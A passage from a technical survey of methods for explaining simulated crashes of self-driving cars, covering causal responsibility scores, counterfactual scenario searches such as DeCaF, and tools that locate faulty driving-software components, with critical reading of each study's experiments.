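In the four-obstacle example, the sufficient explanations are {A, B} and {B, C}, and the necessary explanations are {B} and {A, C}. Both necessary explanations are minimal despite their different sizes, but {B, D} is not, because removing B alone prevents the crash. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the formal definition with Wright's NESS test, a legal test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. A also passes this test, since removing it from {A, B} prevents the crash.

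Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turned this into a score, using an election as an example. If a candidate wins 11–0, six votes would have to change to reverse the result, so each of her voters has a responsibility of 1/6. If she wins 6–5, one changed vote is enough, so each of her voters has a responsibility of 1. An obstacle's degree of responsibility is likewise one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. B therefore scores 1, A and C score 1/2 each, and D scores 0, which is the same order as their Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0.

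The responsibility score also separates the two cars that had identical Shapley values. The second car crashes when B is present, or when A and C are both present. Its sufficient explanations are {B} and {A, C}, and its necessary explanations are {A, B} and {B, C}. A, B and C therefore each have a responsibility of 1/2. These scores correctly imply that removing B alone won't prevent the crash, but they don't show that B can cause the crash alone, while neither A nor C can.

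The second car's sufficient sets are the first car's necessary sets, and vice versa. For both cars, every necessary set contains at least one obstacle from each sufficient set. Whenever adding obstacles never prevents a crash, the necessary sets are exactly the minimal sets with this property. Yaacov and colleagues say that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other. That is true of a single explanation, but in such cases a complete list of one kind determines the other.

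The deduction fails when an extra obstacle can prevent a crash. In the earlier example with E, F, G and H, the car crashes in only two cases, when E and F are both present and when G is present with at most one other obstacle. The necessary explanations are {E} and {F}, so E and F each have a responsibility of 1 and G has 0. For an engineer who wants to know what caused this crash, responsibility is a better measure than the Shapley values, which were highest for G.

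But the smallest sufficient explanation is {G}. The definition only requires G to cause the crash when every other obstacle is absent, so a sufficient explanation may not cause it when others are present. Yaacov and colleagues suggest producing more failures of the same type by keeping the obstacles in a sufficient explanation and varying the rest, but this would often not work for a set like {G}.

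### From images to driving

Researchers had already used these definitions to explain image classifiers, where a program can black out any pixel and the output is a single label. To apply them to a car on a track, Elimelech and colleagues added the three restrictions described earlier: parameters stay fixed, only obstacles the lidar registered can be part of an explanation, and the original type of failure must recur. The unobserved obstacles still stay in the causal model because a car that gets past its original crash site may hit one of them, and that collision rules out the selection under test.

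The resulting model has only two layers, the obstacles and the outcome. It can't represent intermediate facts, such as Billy's rock never hitting the bottle, so it can't handle every case of preemption. Suppose that A makes the car swerve towards the exit barrier, and that C, further along, would have caused the same swerve if A had not been there. Like Billy's rock, C didn't cause the outcome, but it still has a responsibility of 1/2, the same as A. Leaving out unobserved obstacles helps only if the car crashed before it sensed C. Elimelech and colleagues note that a model with more layers could represent the order of events, but explanations would take much longer to compute.

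### Searching for a sufficient explanation

A complete search runs every subset of the observed obstacles, which is slow. Elimelech and colleagues therefore use estimated responsibility to decide which obstacles to try first:

1. Remove a random selection of observed obstacles, run the simulator, and repeat this for a fixed number of samples.
2. Keep the selections whose removal ended the original failure, and discard any that contains a smaller one. Each obstacle's estimated responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest remaining selection that includes it.
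3. Start with an empty track and add obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the original failure recurs.
4. Optionally, run every subset of the obstacles added so far and keep the smallest one that reproduces the failure.

If the ranking in the four-obstacle example is B, A, C, D, the car finishes when only B is present and crashes when B and A are both present, so the search stops there. The estimates can be wrong; for example, D would get a score of 1/2 if one sample removed B and D together and no sample removed B alone. Such an error lengthens the search but doesn't invalidate it, because the algorithm accepts a set only after a run with that set reproduces the original failure.

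The experiment covered 32 crashes on tracks of the same shape, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The smallest explanation had a median size of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3 obstacles, respectively. The guided search also found an explanation of the smallest size in every case when it included step 4. The table shows the median number of simulator runs it needed, including the samples.

| Obstacles | Every subset | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
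|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The guided search needed more runs than the complete one in six of these twelve settings, although the paper concludes that it needs fewer. With 6 obstacles it needed more at every sample size, because the samples alone outnumber the 64 subsets. With 9 obstacles it needed more with 200 and 300 samples. It also needed more with 15 obstacles and 100 samples, because the ranking was so poor that step 3 typically added nine or ten obstacles before the crash recurred, which left step 4 with hundreds of subsets or more to run. Guidance helped most with 12 and 15 obstacles and 200 samples, where it cut the number of runs by about two thirds.

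Without step 4, the search took 105 to 109 runs with 100 samples, but the explanations were much larger. With 15 obstacles, their median size was 9.5. The complete search took a median of 1,152 runs for this group, which implies that the car had observed about eight to eleven obstacles in a typical crash, so an explanation of size 9.5 leaves out very little.

The complete search is also a weak baseline because it continues after it has found an explanation. A search that starts with the smallest subsets and stops at the first success would need at most 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 runs to find a three-obstacle explanation among eleven observed obstacles, fewer than the guided search's best median of 399. Delta debugging would need at most 154 runs, but might not find the smallest explanation. So the experiment shows that guided search can need fewer runs than testing every subset, but not that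 it needs fewer than simpler methods.

### Searching for a necessary explanation

Yaacov and colleagues used the same approach to search for what would prevent a crash. Their algorithm samples 50 random removals, ranks the obstacles by estimated responsibility, and removes them from the full track in that order until the original failure disappears. It then looks for a smaller set among the removed obstacles that also prevents it. This time the baseline tries the smallest sets first and stops as soon as one works, which makes the comparison fairer than in the earlier study.

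They ran both searches on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, LiteRacer, which Elimelech and colleagues had also used, and the more detailed MetaDrive. The crashes came from twelve LiteRacer tracks and three MetaDrive tracks, with 20 crashes per track for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19. The car had observed every obstacle, and the algorithm could not remove the one the car hit. The table shows the reported numbers of runs, averaged over each simulator's tracks.

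| Obstacles | LiteRacer, smallest first | LiteRacer, guided | MetaDrive, smallest first | MetaDrive, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 323 | 169 | 494 | 390 |
| 16 | 387 | 196 | 658 | 516 |
| 17 | 526 | 301 | 946 | 749 |
| 18 | 739 | 425 | 1,174 | 953 |
| 19 | 1,119 | 746 | 704 | 624 |

The guided search needed fewer runs in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. Overall, it saved 41% of the runs on LiteRacer and 19% on MetaDrive. The paper doesn't make clear whether its figures include the 50 samples. If they don't, adding 50 runs to each guided figure would reverse the result in only two combinations, both on MetaDrive.

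The baseline's figures also suggest how common overdetermination is. With 15 obstacles, 14 of them removable, removing each obstacle and each pair in turn takes at most 106 runs. The baseline needed at least 159 runs on every track. So every track had some crashes that still happened after the removal of any one or two obstacles, and an engineer who tested obstacles one at a time would have found no cause for them.

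Some searches take many runs even with guidance. On one short, narrow LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the guided search took 2,305 runs and the baseline took 3,169. Those 2,305 runs take about an hour in LiteRacer, but would take more than two days at the minute and a half per run that Amini and colleagues measured for CARLA's built-in controller.

Yaacov and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm finds a necessary explanation, on the assumption that removing all obstacles ends the crash. In the experiment, however, the obstacle that the car hits always stays on the track. If the car would hit it even with nothing else around, no necessary explanation exists. The algorithm also accepts any change of outcome, including a crash into a different obstacle. (The same paper uses necessary explanations to generate passing scenarios and compares the results with a tool called DeCaF.)

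### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and a slight shift might have been enough. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore let obstacles move and score them by the size of the change. An obstacle's distance-weighted responsibility is

1 / (1 + d)

where d is the distance between the original scenario and the closest one that ends the failure by changing a minimal set of obstacles including this one. If no such scenario exists, the score is 0. If d simply counts the changed obstacles, the ranking is the same as for the ordinary degree of responsibility.

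In the four-obstacle example, suppose that moving B by 1.5 m prevents the crash, and so does moving both A and C by 0.2 m. The Euclidean distance for A and C is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, so each scores 1/(1 + 0.28) ≈ 0.78, while B scores 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40. A and C now rank above B because moving them changes the scenario less. When obstacles could only be removed, B ranked higher because preventing the crash took one removal instead of two.

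The scores depend on the unit of length. In centimetres, A and C would score about 0.03 and B less than 0.01, so only their order is meaningful, and that order depends on how one measures distance. In this study, an obstacle's position is expressed as fractions of the track's width and length. If the distance uses these coordinates directly, a shift across a tenth of the width counts as much as a shift along a tenth of the length, even though the second shift may be many times longer.

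One crash in the paper shows why ordinary responsibility can be a poor guide to which obstacles are sufficient for a failure. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1, but the only sufficient explanation is {7, 8, 9}. Distance-weighted responsibility, based on 200 samples, is higher for those three obstacles (0.90 for 8, 0.66 for 9 and 0.55 for 7) than for the other two (0.38 for 5 and 0.36 for 0).

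The same crash shows that a neural controller can behave like the example with obstacle G. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 cause the crash when they are alone on the track, but not when only obstacle 0 is removed from the full track. Some of the other obstacles must therefore prevent the crash in that case, so a complete list of sufficient explanations would not show which obstacles to remove.

The experiment used 100 crashes on each of 15 LiteRacer and MetaDrive tracks, with 10 to 14 obstacles. The algorithm searched for sufficient explanations, but it ranked obstacles by whether changing them ends the failure, because too few randomly changed scenarios still crash to provide much data. It sampled 50 or 100 random changes for each crash. The distance-weighted ranking needed fewer runs to find an explanation than the ordinary one, often by a wide margin.

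Yaacov and colleagues also measured how well each ranking works when a crash has several explanations. They found all the sufficient explanations, then added obstacles to a set in ranked order and recorded at each step the share of explanations that the set fully contained. The area under this curve is larger when the obstacles that belong to explanations come early. With the distance-weighted ranking, the average area over all settings rose from 0.16 to 0.33 on LiteRacer and from 0.25 to 0.37 on MetaDrive. This ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 settings and tied in the other.

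Ordinary responsibility did surprisingly badly, and its ranking may have been little better than chance. For a crash with twelve obstacles and one explanation made up of three of them, a perfect ranking would score about 0.75 and a random one about 0.19. Ordinary responsibility averaged 0.16 on LiteRacer. The comparison is rough because larger explanations would lower the random score.

The reason for the improvement is less certain, because the two methods differ in two ways. The ordinary method removes obstacles and counts them, while the distance-weighted method moves them and measures how far. Small shifts may be a better way to find out which obstacles matter, regardless of how the changes are scored. Testing a method that moves obstacles but only counts how many it moved would separate the two effects.

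### What the searches assume

All three studies assume that the same scenario always produces the same run. Many simulators don't behave this way, and this can affect the algorithms' results. Suppose a crash recurs in 60% of runs, and one sample removes only D, which has no effect. The car still has a 40% chance of finishing, and if it does, D gets a responsibility of 1. Later samples can't correct this, because the algorithm keeps the highest score recorded for each obstacle. The search for a necessary explanation may also return {D}, because it too checks each candidate with a single run. Running each candidate 30 times, as Valle and colleagues did for flaky systems, would reduce such errors but increase a search from 399 runs to about 12,000.

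The models also treat obstacles as independent, so removing one doesn't move the others. This is reasonable for circles on a track but not for traffic. If a tester removes a parked van, the driver behind it no longer has to pull out, so the new run differs from the old one in two ways. Replaying the other vehicles' recorded movements would prevent the second change, but those vehicles would then not react to the tested car.

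The results also depend on the failure types the user chooses. In the example with obstacle G, {G} is no longer a sufficient explanation if the car hits a different object on the emptier tracks and the oracle classifies the two collisions as different failure types.

The worst-case number of runs doubles with each additional removable obstacle. With 19 obstacles, 18 of them removable, there are 262,144 selections to try. The experiments stop at 19 obstacles, but a city street may contain hundreds of removable things. Treating a row of parked cars as a single element would shorten the search, but it could then show only that the row mattered, not which car.

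## What is the smallest change that would have prevented the failure?

A necessary explanation lists the elements whose removal prevents the failure. But an engineer can't remove a car's speed or the position of its accelerator pedal, and she may want to know how far an obstacle would have had to move. A counterfactual scenario covers both cases. It is close to the failing scenario, but the system passes. The explanation is the difference between the two, for example "with the van half a metre further left, the car would have got through".

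### Choosing what counts as smallest

Finding a counterfactual scenario is an optimisation problem. Given the failing scenario x, the task is to find the scenario x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), provided that the system passes in x′ and x′ is in P

where d is a distance measure and P is the set of scenarios the tester is willing to consider. Both choices affect the answer.

Suppose again that a car crashes exactly when the gap is under 8 m and the speed is over 15 m/s, and that the failing run had a gap of 5 m and a speed of 20 m/s. Widening the gap by 3 m prevents the crash, and so does slowing down by 5 m/s. In raw numbers, widening the gap is the smaller change. If the tester first divides each change by the feature's range, say 20 m for the gap and 40 m/s for the speed, the changes become 0.15 and 0.125, so slowing down is the smaller change.

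The explanation also depends on how distance is measured. Minimizing Euclidean distance generally produces several small changes rather than one large one, as it did with the shifted obstacles on the four-obstacle track, so the explanation may list many features. Minimizing the number of changed features instead gives shorter explanations, but the changes may be large.

The set P determines which features may change. If the car's own software chooses its speed, the tester can't set it, so only the gap can change. P should also exclude impossible scenarios, such as a pedestrian standing inside a van. Some simulators run these without an error, so the tester has to think of the constraint in advance.

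The closest passing scenario is very similar to failing ones, so a slight disturbance may bring the failure back. If the test is flaky, a search that runs each candidate once may also return a scenario that barely differs from the failing one and passed only by chance. Running the final scenario repeatedly would show whether it passes reliably.

### DeCaF

Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, apply this idea to systems whose inputs are signals that vary over time. Their tool, DeCaF, describes each signal by a few control points, each of which sets the signal's value for a fixed stretch of time. It works in five steps:

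1. Search the simulator for inputs that come as close as possible to violating a requirement, and record the best input of each search with its pass or fail verdict.
2. Train a surrogate model on these records to predict the verdict from the control points.
3. For each failing test, look for altered control points that the surrogate predicts will pass.
4. Run these candidates in the simulator and keep those that really do pass.
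5. Fit a tree to the successful candidates and read off a success assertion, a condition on the inputs that should lead to a pass.

The surrogate learns correlations between inputs and verdicts, like the surrogates described earlier, although Ghazal and colleagues call it a causal model. The causal evidence comes from step 4, where the simulator runs the changed input.

Step 3 has three versions. Random search changes control points at random. A genetic algorithm keeps two groups of candidates, moving the predicted passes closer to the original test and the predicted failures towards a pass. The nearest-neighbour version looks up the closest passing tests in the training data.

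One example concerns a model of an automatic gearbox. A test lasts 50 seconds, and the engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute. Seven control points set the throttle, on a scale from 0 to 100, and three set the brake, from 0 to 325. In the failing test, the engine exceeds its limit within ten seconds. The counterfactual changes the first and sixth throttle values and the second brake value, and the success assertion has three conditions:

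- The throttle is at most 54.5 for the first 7.1 seconds.
- The throttle is at most 59.3 from about 36 to 42 seconds.
- The brake is at least 212.3 from about 17 to 33 seconds.

Only the throttle limit in the first seven seconds could have prevented the original violation, because the other two changes come after the violation. Those later changes may still be useful if the engine limit applies to the whole test. A car that starts more gently may be in a different gear later, and the original inputs could then push the engine over the limit. One more simulation, with only the first throttle value changed, would show whether the later changes are needed. The assertion also doesn't restrict the throttle from 17 to 33 seconds, so it allows a driver to accelerate and brake hard at the same time.

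### Which version of DeCaF works best?

The evaluation used three systems: the gearbox, an adaptive cruise control, and a line of five cars in which the test inputs control only the leader. Of 670 tests, 402 failed. Ghazal and colleagues combined each search with two surrogates: a random forest, and M5, a decision tree with a regression formula in each leaf. The success rate in the table is the share of failing tests for which DeCaF found a counterfactual that passed in the simulator. Necessity and sufficiency range from 0 to 1. All figures are averages over the three systems unless marked otherwise.

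| Search and surrogate | Success | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, M5 | 82% | 0.55 | 0.88 (one system) |
| Genetic, random forest | 70% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbour, random forest | 61% | 0.62 | 0.92 (one system) |
| Random, M5 | 55% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Random, random forest | 46% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Genetic, M5 | 36% | 0.71 (two systems) | 0.96 (two systems) |

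According to the paper's abstract, nearest neighbour with M5 has the best success rate, and the genetic algorithm with a random forest has "the strongest balance between success and causal precision". The table supports the claim about success, but nearest neighbour's lead shrinks from 12 percentage points to about 5 when all 402 failing tests are pooled instead of each system getting equal weight. On the line of cars, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, at 73% against 59%.

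The claim about balance is a judgement, because random search has the best necessity and sufficiency scores. The genetic version is better overall only if its higher success rate outweighs those scores. The scores also cover only the failures that each version repaired, and random search may have repaired only the easier ones.

To measure necessity, the researchers restored one changed input signal to its original values and checked whether the failure returned. Every version scored 1.00 on the cruise control. The only input the paper names for that system is the acceleration of the car ahead. If it is the only one, restoring it recreates the original failing test, so the failure is certain to return and the perfect score is not evidence of necessity. Excluding the cruise control results lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.33 for nearest neighbour with M5 and from 0.72 to 0.58 for the genetic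 version.

To measure sufficiency, they kept the changed control points, gave all the others random values 50 times, and counted how often the system passed. A high score is good evidence only if the system usually fails on random inputs, and the paper doesn't report how often it does. The nearest-neighbour search has a score only for the line of cars, because on the other two systems it changed every control point, leaving none to randomise. A neighbouring test is a separate test that will usually differ from the original at every control point, so it is a poor example of a minimal change.

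The success assertions are short, averaging 1.7 conditions with nearest neighbour and M5 and 2.4 with the genetic version. They cover nearly all of the counterfactuals they came from, but each failing test has at most seven. Ghazal and colleagues also tested each assertion on 50 new inputs that satisfied it, changing only the control points that the counterfactual had changed. Of these inputs, 71% passed with nearest neighbour and M5, and 69% with the genetic version. Nearly a third of them still failed, although Ghazal and colleagues describe the assertions as guaranteeing correct behaviour. A guarantee would require a proof, like those that EPIcuRus obtains with a model checker.

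### Changing only the necessary elements

Yaacov and colleagues use necessary explanations to narrow the search. Their method uses a third of its simulator runs to find these explanations for the crash. In each remaining run, it picks one at random and moves only the obstacles in it. They compared this method with the version of DeCaF that uses nearest neighbours and M5, and with a random search that can move any obstacle and keeps the closest success. They used the same tracks and numbers of obstacles as in their earlier experiment, again with 20 crashes per setting.

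With 400 runs per crash in LiteRacer, the simpler simulator, both the restricted search and random search found a counterfactual for every crash, while DeCaF missed some. However, the counterfactuals from random search were not close to the failing scenarios. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but the restricted search had the highest success rate in every setting. The table gives the MetaDrive success rates at 100 runs, the average distance between the failing and passing scenarios at 400 runs, and the average time per crash at 400 runs with 19 obstacles.

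| Measure | Restricted search | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, MetaDrive, 100 runs | 80% | 47% | 57% |
| Distance, LiteRacer | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Distance, MetaDrive | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Time, LiteRacer | 13 min | 20 min | 13 min |
| Time, MetaDrive | 11 min | 15 min | 10 min |

The restricted search found closer counterfactuals than DeCaF in 74 of the 75 settings. This comparison includes only crashes for which all three methods succeeded, which leaves out the hardest ones. At 300 runs, random search had a higher success rate in one MetaDrive setting, by one crash in 20.

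Random search has a higher success rate than DeCaF here, whereas Ghazal and colleagues found it the weakest of their three strategies. But the two random searches differ in that DeCaF's relies on the surrogate to choose candidates, while Yaacov and colleagues ran every candidate in the simulator.

Yaacov and colleagues designed the winning method and ran this comparison, and some of their choices probably put DeCaF at a disadvantage. DeCaF was built for signals, not obstacle positions. In its own evaluation, each of the 670 tests came from a search of up to 300 simulations, so a total budget of 400 runs gives its surrogate much less to learn from. They chose the version of DeCaF with the best published success rate, but that version also tends to change everything.

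The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right obstacles. Moving two obstacles by a given amount each produces a third of the Euclidean distance of moving 18 by that amount, and in LiteRacer the restricted search's distance was about a third of the random search's. A random search that moved only two or three arbitrary obstacles would be a fairer baseline for distance. Such a search would often move the wrong obstacles and fail to prevent the crash, so the higher success rate in MetaDrive is better evidence for the causal analysis. Even there, success means only that the original failure didn't recur, so some of the counterfactuals may end in a crash into a different obstacle.

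### How far can a scenario change and still fail?

A counterfactual is one point just beyond the boundary of a failure. Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2017), in *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied the failing side of this boundary. They looked for a range around each input value of a failing test within which the system almost always fails. Together, the ranges form a box around the test.

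They illustrate the method with another gearbox model, in which seven control points set the throttle. The test fails if the car exceeds 120 km/h and the engine exceeds 4,500 revolutions per minute. They varied one control point at a time. For six of the seven, the test still failed at every value from 0 to 100. For the remaining one, the fifth, it failed only at values above 20.

When all seven values varied together, the failure persisted only if the second, third, fifth and sixth stayed close to their original values. The first could vary more, and the fourth and seventh hardly mattered. The seventh takes effect only when the simulation is over, so finding it irrelevant is a useful check on the method. Varying one value at a time wrongly suggested that only the fifth matters, for the same reason that removing one obstacle at a time made A and C look harmless.

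The smallest change to a single value that prevents the failure is lowering the fifth value from 98.6 to below 20. Much smaller changes to several values at once may also prevent it, but a search that changes one value at a time would never find them.

Diwakaran and colleagues accept a box only if every input they draw at random from it fails. They assume at the start that all failure rates are equally likely, so about 300 failures in a row are enough to conclude with 95% probability that at least 99% of the box fails. One limitation is that a box can't express a trade-off such as "the second and third values must add up to at least 180". Yaacov and colleagues class this kind of analysis as a way to reproduce failures, because it shows what an engineer can vary and still get the failure.

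### Rewinding a drive

DeCaF's gearbox example included changes that came after the failure. One way to avoid this is to rewind the simulation to a moment before the failure and run it forward again. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to explain a self-driving car's decisions to its passengers.

The CEMA method goes back to a point before the decision and simulates 100 possible continuations, in which the other vehicles may behave differently. It records whether the car makes the same decision in each, then fits a simple classifier that predicts the decision from features such as "vehicle 1 slows down". The features with the largest weights become the explanation. CEMA also compares the car's average rewards with and without the decision to show what the car gained from it. In one scenario, another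 car cuts in and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. CEMA's explanation is that the other car was slower and that changing lanes shortened the journey.

CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts in four scenarios. The experts were the planner's developers, one of whom also co-wrote the CEMA paper. CEMA still found the main causes in a scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features, and when it used far fewer than 100 simulations. In a survey of 200 people, participants rated its explanations at least as highly as other participants' best ones. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, not whether they are correct.

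The same procedure could explain a crash, with "the car crashed" in place of the decision, although Gyevnar and colleagues did not test this. It measures what tends to accompany the decision across many continuations instead of looking for the smallest change, so it depends less on a single change that happened to work. But features that occur together remain hard to separate. A car that is about to turn right also brakes, so the weights can't reliably show which of the two made the self-driving car change lanes. Simulating cars that brake without turning would separate them.

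### Counterfactual images

Earlier work on driving often changed camera images instead of scenarios. In *OCTET* (2023), Zemni, Chen and colleagues use a generative model that represents a street scene as a set of objects. The method adjusts the position or appearance of these objects until the output of a driving decision network changes. The user can restrict the changes to particular objects, which corresponds to choosing P. *SAFE* (2023), by Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, uses a saliency map to confine the changes to regions that influenced the network, so it has the same weaknesses as saliency maps. *SAFE-RL* (2024) extends the approach to agents trained by reinforcement learning and uses several past frames.

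These methods change a network's input but don't simulate the drive that follows. Changing the network's output on one image may not change the outcome, because the car receives many more images before it reaches the obstacle. DeCaF and the restricted search avoid this problem by running every final candidate in the simulator.

### Does the smallest change reveal the cause?

If a change prevents the failure in the simulator, the features it altered had some causal role, provided that the test isn't flaky. Yaacov and colleagues formalize this as a distance-weighted cause. A set of elements qualifies if changing them prevents the failure and no closer change to the same elements, or to only some of them, would also prevent it. The elements altered in the closest counterfactual overall therefore always qualify.

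A search for the smallest change can miss other causes. On the four-obstacle track, both B and the pair of A and C are distance-weighted causes, but the search returns only A and C. An engineer who reads the result as "the crash happened because of A and C" will overlook B, even though neither A nor C could have caused the crash without it. Asking for several counterfactuals that alter different elements would reduce this risk.

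Real searches also stop at a passing scenario that is close to the failing one but not necessarily the closest, so some of its changes may be unnecessary. The tester can remove these with delta debugging, by treating each change as a part and undoing changes for as long as the system still passes. For the ten control points of DeCaF's gearbox, this takes at most 130 runs. It would have been especially useful for the nearest-neighbour counterfactuals that changed every control point.

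The smallest change that prevents a failure may not correct the underlying fault. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian at night and hits him. The closest counterfactual might place him half a metre further from the road, where the car would pass him, still without detecting him. It is true that he was half a metre too close, and removing him would also have prevented the crash, but neither explanation identifies the darkness as a cause. Daylight would have prevented the crash by letting the car detect him, but it is a much larger change, so a search for the smallest change would not select it.

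The tester can often recognise such cases by comparing the car's trajectory in the two runs. If the car drove the same path at the same speed both times, the change only moved the pedestrian out of the way. She can then repeat the search with P limited to scenarios in which the pedestrian still crosses the car's path, so the car can pass only by reacting to him.

The gearbox example requires a different check, which is whether drivers ever press the accelerator beyond 54.5 when setting off. Pressing it less hard predictably keeps the engine below its limit, but that doesn't show a fault in the gearbox. Ghazal and colleagues intend DeCaF partly to separate real bugs from tests that violate assumptions about how people will use the system. If drivers never press the pedal that far, the test was unfair. If they do, either the gearbox should have changed gear sooner or some other part of the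 car should have limited the engine speed, and the counterfactual doesn't show which.

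## Which component of the system turned the scenario into a failure?

Knowing that a pedestrian's presence caused a crash doesn't show which module of the driving software was at fault. Besides perception, planning and control modules, many systems have a prediction module, which estimates where other road users will go. It may have predicted that the pedestrian would wait at the kerb. Different teams usually develop these modules, so a company needs to know which team should investigate.

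*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a fatal collision between a self-driving Uber car and a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but classified her as a stationary vehicle. With 1.5 seconds left, it classified her as an unknown stationary object and planned a path around her, which failed because she kept moving. The fault began in perception. US accident investigators found that the changes of classification had cleared the record of her earlier movement, so the software predicted her path incorrectly.

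### Looking for unusual signals

One way to find the faulty component is to compare the system's internal signals in passing and failing runs. CPSDebug, a tool first presented in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* (2019), does this for control systems modelled in Simulink, a widely used design program. Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *CPSDebug*, describe an extended version, which works in four steps:

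1. Run the tests, record the internal signals and label each run pass or fail.
2. Learn properties that hold in the passing runs, such as "this signal is never negative" or a time limit for a switch between two states.
3. Check a failing run against these properties and note when each signal first violates one.
4. Group the violations by time and by the part of the model in which they occur.

One of the examples used to test CPSDebug is an aircraft's elevator, a control surface on the tail, which has backup parts. The test made one position sensor fail after two seconds and another after four. The elevator followed the pilot's commands until the second failure, so the output alone did not reveal the first. CPSDebug found 19 signals that violated a learned property, all at about two or four seconds, and so revealed both failures.

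The evaluation covered only four faults. In the elevator model, which has 426 variables, CPSDebug marked 32 as suspicious for one fault and 59 for the other. In a gearbox model with 51 variables, it marked 3 and 6. The suspicious variables always included one from the faulty part. The original version of CPSDebug had missed one gearbox fault because it could not learn time limits, and the fault changed only the timing of a switch.

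A signal may also violate a property only because the failing scenario is unusual. If the speed never exceeded 20 m/s in the passing runs, a failing run at 25 m/s will violate that limit even if speed had nothing to do with the failure. This was unlikely in the elevator experiment, where the failing runs differed mainly in the faults the researchers had added. It is more likely when a search tool supplies the failures, because such tools look for unusual scenarios. *Search-based Testing for Accurate Fault Localization in CPS* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) later combined formal specifications with a search for new tests to locate faults more accurately.

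### Analysing the recording of a crash

In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) present a tool that needs only a recording of the crash, including the messages that the modules sent each other. They tested it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. ACAV first discards stretches of the recording in which the car is away from junctions, crossings and other road users. This removed 62% of the recording and kept 94% of the safety-critical moments. Keeping just the last eight seconds before each crash removed 54% of the recording and kept 83% of those moments.

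For each remaining moment that may have been dangerous, the tool plots the car's planned distance along its route against time. Another vehicle that will occupy part of the route appears as a rectangle, and the plan is safe if its curve avoids every rectangle. ACAV draws the rectangles both where the software predicted the other vehicles would be and where the rest of the recording shows that they went. It then classifies the error:

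- If the software had marked the other vehicle as one to ignore, the error is a wrong priority.
- If the plan avoids the predicted rectangle but crosses the actual one, the error is a wrong trajectory prediction.
- If the predictions were right but the plan still crosses a rectangle, the error is in planning, either in a decision such as overtaking or in the choice of speed.
- If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, the car was out of control, for example because it skidded.

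None of these categories covers perception, so ACAV can't report that the car failed to detect a pedestrian.

ACAV found at least one such error in 103 of 110 crashes. All 103 included the error "out of control" because every crash happened in simulated rain or snow, so that category doesn't distinguish one crash from another. A further 1,206 crashes came from versions of Apollo with deliberate faults. ACAV was right in 96% of the crashes with prediction faults and 86% of those with planning faults.

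These figures may be too favourable. ACAV treats an error as the main cause if it lasts much longer than the others, and the deliberate faults suited this rule because they were permanent. One of them marked every other road user as one to ignore. A real fault may be a single bad decision, and a long-lasting error may be harmless. ACAV doesn't rerun the scenario without the error, so it doesn't check whether the failure would still have happened.

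### Replacing a component with a perfect one

Wan and colleagues rerun the scenario with what they call idealised component substitutes. The simulator already has the information that driving software must estimate, including the position of every object and the path it will follow. It can therefore supply perfect outputs for perception, prediction and localisation (estimating the car's own position). For control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. Planning has no substitute, because no known algorithm always finds the best path in the time available.

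The procedure has three steps:

1. Use perfect outputs for everything except planning and rerun the scenario. If the violation still occurs, attribute it to planning.
2. Otherwise, correct one component at a time, in the order perception, prediction, control, localisation. Attribute the violation to the first component whose correction prevents it.
3. Within that component, find the message that the developers should examine.

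The order in step 2 matters because perfect predictions come from the simulator and don't depend on what perception detected. They would also prevent a crash that began with a missed pedestrian, so testing prediction first could make a perception failure look like a prediction failure.

Step 3 is necessary because each component sends at least ten messages a second, or 600 to 1,200 in a test of one to two minutes. For components other than planning, the program looks for the last message at which switching to correct outputs would still have prevented the violation. Earlier errors may be harmless, because the car can misclassify a distant pedestrian and still recognise him in time. The program uses binary search, which halves the range with each rerun, so about 11 reruns are enough for 1,200 messages. For planning, it selects the first planned path that breaks a driving rule, since no plan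 can prevent a crash once the car is too close to stop.

The tool identified the right component and message for all eight real Apollo bugs. Seven of these bugs were in planning, so a tool that always named planning would have got the component right seven times. About 40 deliberate faults, spread over all five components, provide better evidence. The tool identified the right component every time and the wrong message only once, for a control fault, where it was off by less than a second. It took two to four minutes on each real planning bug and an average of 15 to 20 minutes on deliberate faults in the other components.

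One of the real bugs made the car stop for two obstacles that were completely outside its lane. Wan and colleagues compared the code that ran during the faulty planning step with the code that ran during a correct one. This narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines to 53, including the faulty check of the remaining space.

### When more than one component is involved

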